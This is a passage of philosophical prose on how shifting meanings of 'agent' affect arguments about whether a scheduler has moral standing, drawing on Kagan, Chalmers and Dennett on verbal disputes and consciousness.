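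The third role is to identify what deserves moral concern, and here a change of meaning can make a bad argument look good. Someone might argue that all agents have moral standing and a scheduler is an agent, so a scheduler has moral standing. The second premise is true of agent₁, Ruth's sense of the word. But the first premise is most plausible for much more sophisticated agents, such as those that can reflect on their own goals. If "agent" means the same thing in both premises, at least one of them loses most of its support.

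Kagan and colleagues think two systems with the same informational properties should be described the same way, whatever they are made of, but they deny that this makes the systems morally equivalent.

Agreeing on a definition of "agent" would not end the moral dispute. Ruth and Omar could use the word the same way and still disagree about whether a scheduler feels anything, or whether anyone ought to care if it fails to reach its target. Chalmers thinks these can be real disagreements even if nobody can put them in simpler terms. He reads Dennett as holding that once we know everything a system can do, including how it discriminates and reports, any further question about its consciousness is empty. Chalmers and Dennett therefore also disagree about whether such a dispute over the scheduler would be verbal.
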